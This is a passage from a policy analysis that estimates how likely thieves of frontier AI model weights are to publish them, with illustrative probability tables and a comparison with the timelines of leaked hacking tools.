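An exploit is usually worth almost nothing to the thief within months of being published. How much value model weights keep after publication depends on what the thief wants them for. Fraudsters who use a model to write phishing emails can keep doing so when others have the same model, so the weights may be almost as valuable to them as before. They would lose little by publishing, though they may not gain much either. A government that wants to get ahead of other governments would lose much more of the weights' value. The analogy with hacking tools therefore understates how willing some criminals might be to publish weights, but it is fairly accurate for states.

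Weights are also harder to use than an exploit, which may run on an ordinary laptop. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 and companies instead spend much more computing power on each answer. Running a stolen model on the scale of a leading company would then cost far more than training it had, so Ord concludes that stealing weights would become less worthwhile.

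Training costs have kept rising. RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, while the International AI Safety Report puts the cost of closed models in the hundreds of millions. Stolen weights therefore save a thief more than they would in Ord's scenario. His point about running costs still holds for someone who wants to serve millions of users, but many misuses require far less computing. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or less than $7 per million words. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so a difficult task can cost much more, but a criminal with one target may still be able to afford it.

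The thief would still need suitable computers and people who know how to set the model up. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from the largest open models. Hosting services could make these models accessible to more people, since they run large models for customers who don't own the hardware. A reputable company would probably refuse to host a model it knew to be stolen, because the owner would sue, but a company in a country that ignored American courts might accept it.

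Criminals can also use other people's computers. In the second Fireworks breach, the intruders ran their own work on the company's development machines, Greig reports. Google's investigators have seen thieves hijack companies' access to AI models and run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. So many more people could probably use a published model than could afford to run it themselves, though still fewer than could use EternalBlue.

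Publishing stolen weights would also help defenders less than publishing stolen exploits does. A software maker can learn from a published exploit which flaw to fix, but weights don't identify any particular flaw. Defenders could use the model to look for flaws in their own software, but attackers could use it to look for the same flaws and exploit them before users install updates.

### A rough estimate of the chance

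The chance that thieves would publish stolen weights depends on who the thieves are and how often each kind publishes. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers below are illustrative assumptions. They apply only if somebody has already stolen the weights of a leading model.

| Thief | Assumed share of thefts | Assumed chance of publishing | Contribution to total | Range tried for that chance | Resulting total |
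|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State services | 60% | 5% | 3 points | 1% to 20% | 18% to 29% |
| Criminal groups | 20% | 40% | 8 points | 10% to 70% | 14% to 26% |
| Insiders | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points | 10% to 50% | 17% to 23% |
| Activists and amateurs | 5% | 90% | 4.5 points | 70% to 100% | 19% to 21% |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives 20 percent. The 5 percent for states is low because Buckeye, APT31 and similar groups are secretive, but it is not zero because a government may have been behind the Shadow Brokers or the OilRig leak. The 30 percent for insiders is close to the one in three identified insiders who published, which is a very small sample. Criminals get 40 percent because most extortion victims don't pay, although some gangs would sell the weights or use them without making a demand.

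The total depends most on the share of thefts that states commit. If that share rises from 60 to 90 percent, with the other groups shrinking in proportion, the total falls to 9 percent. If it drops to 30 percent, the total rises to 31 percent. None of the ranges in the table changes the total as much, though different ranges might. The state share is also unusually hard to estimate, because spy services are good at hiding what they steal. If only states could steal a leading model, about 5 percent of thefts would lead to publication under these assumptions.

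Publicly known cases could overstate how often thieves publish what they steal. Suppose 20 of 100 thefts end in publication. The public would learn of all 20, but perhaps of only a quarter of the other 80, which is another 20. Half of the known thefts would then have ended in publication, compared with a fifth of all thefts. The early leaks of LLaMA and miqu may be weak evidence about thefts in general for the same reason.

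### What a late release would add

A published stolen model adds less for the public if an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared soon anyway. In early 2026, estimates put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Those estimates rest partly on older work, and the gap may be shorter now. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, from August 2026, says the gap has narrowed considerably but gives no figure in months.

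If a thief takes the weights on the day the developer releases the model to its customers, the months gained by publishing them equal the time open models trail behind minus the thief's delay. For example, if open models trail by 12 months and the thief publishes after two, everyone gets a model that capable ten months early. The table applies this calculation to the delays in four of the tool cases.

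| Case that supplies the delay | Months from theft to publication | Months gained with a 6-month gap | Months gained with a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| DarkSword | Probably 4 at most | At least 2 | At least 8 |
| Vault 7 | 10.5 | None | 1.5 |
| Shadow Brokers' first release | About 36 | None | None |

A thief who published as quickly as Phineas Fisher would make a real difference in either column. One who waited as long as WikiLeaks did would make little or none, and after three years the model would be mostly of historical interest. If the gap has shrunk to three months, a delay like Fisher's would leave only six weeks of it.

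A thief who planned to publish model weights would probably not wait this long. Many zero-days stayed secret for years, so a thief could hold them for a long time and still have something worth publishing. Somebody who wants to hurt an AI company by publishing its model has only months to do it.

A thief might also take a model before its release. The time between the theft and the planned release must then be added to the gap. If a thief stole a model four months before release and waited as long to publish it as in the Vault 7 case, the public would gain nothing with a 6-month gap and five and a half months with a 12-month gap. Some companies also keep models for internal use only, and those models have no release date to count from.

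The average gap between open and closed models can be wrong for a particular skill. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model. Stolen weights would have added very little in that area. Mythos, by contrast, was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Mozilla used it to identify and patch 271 in the Firefox browser. If a thief had published Mythos in its first weeks, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before Mozilla fixed them. A year later, only copies of Firefox that nobody had updated would still have had the flaws.
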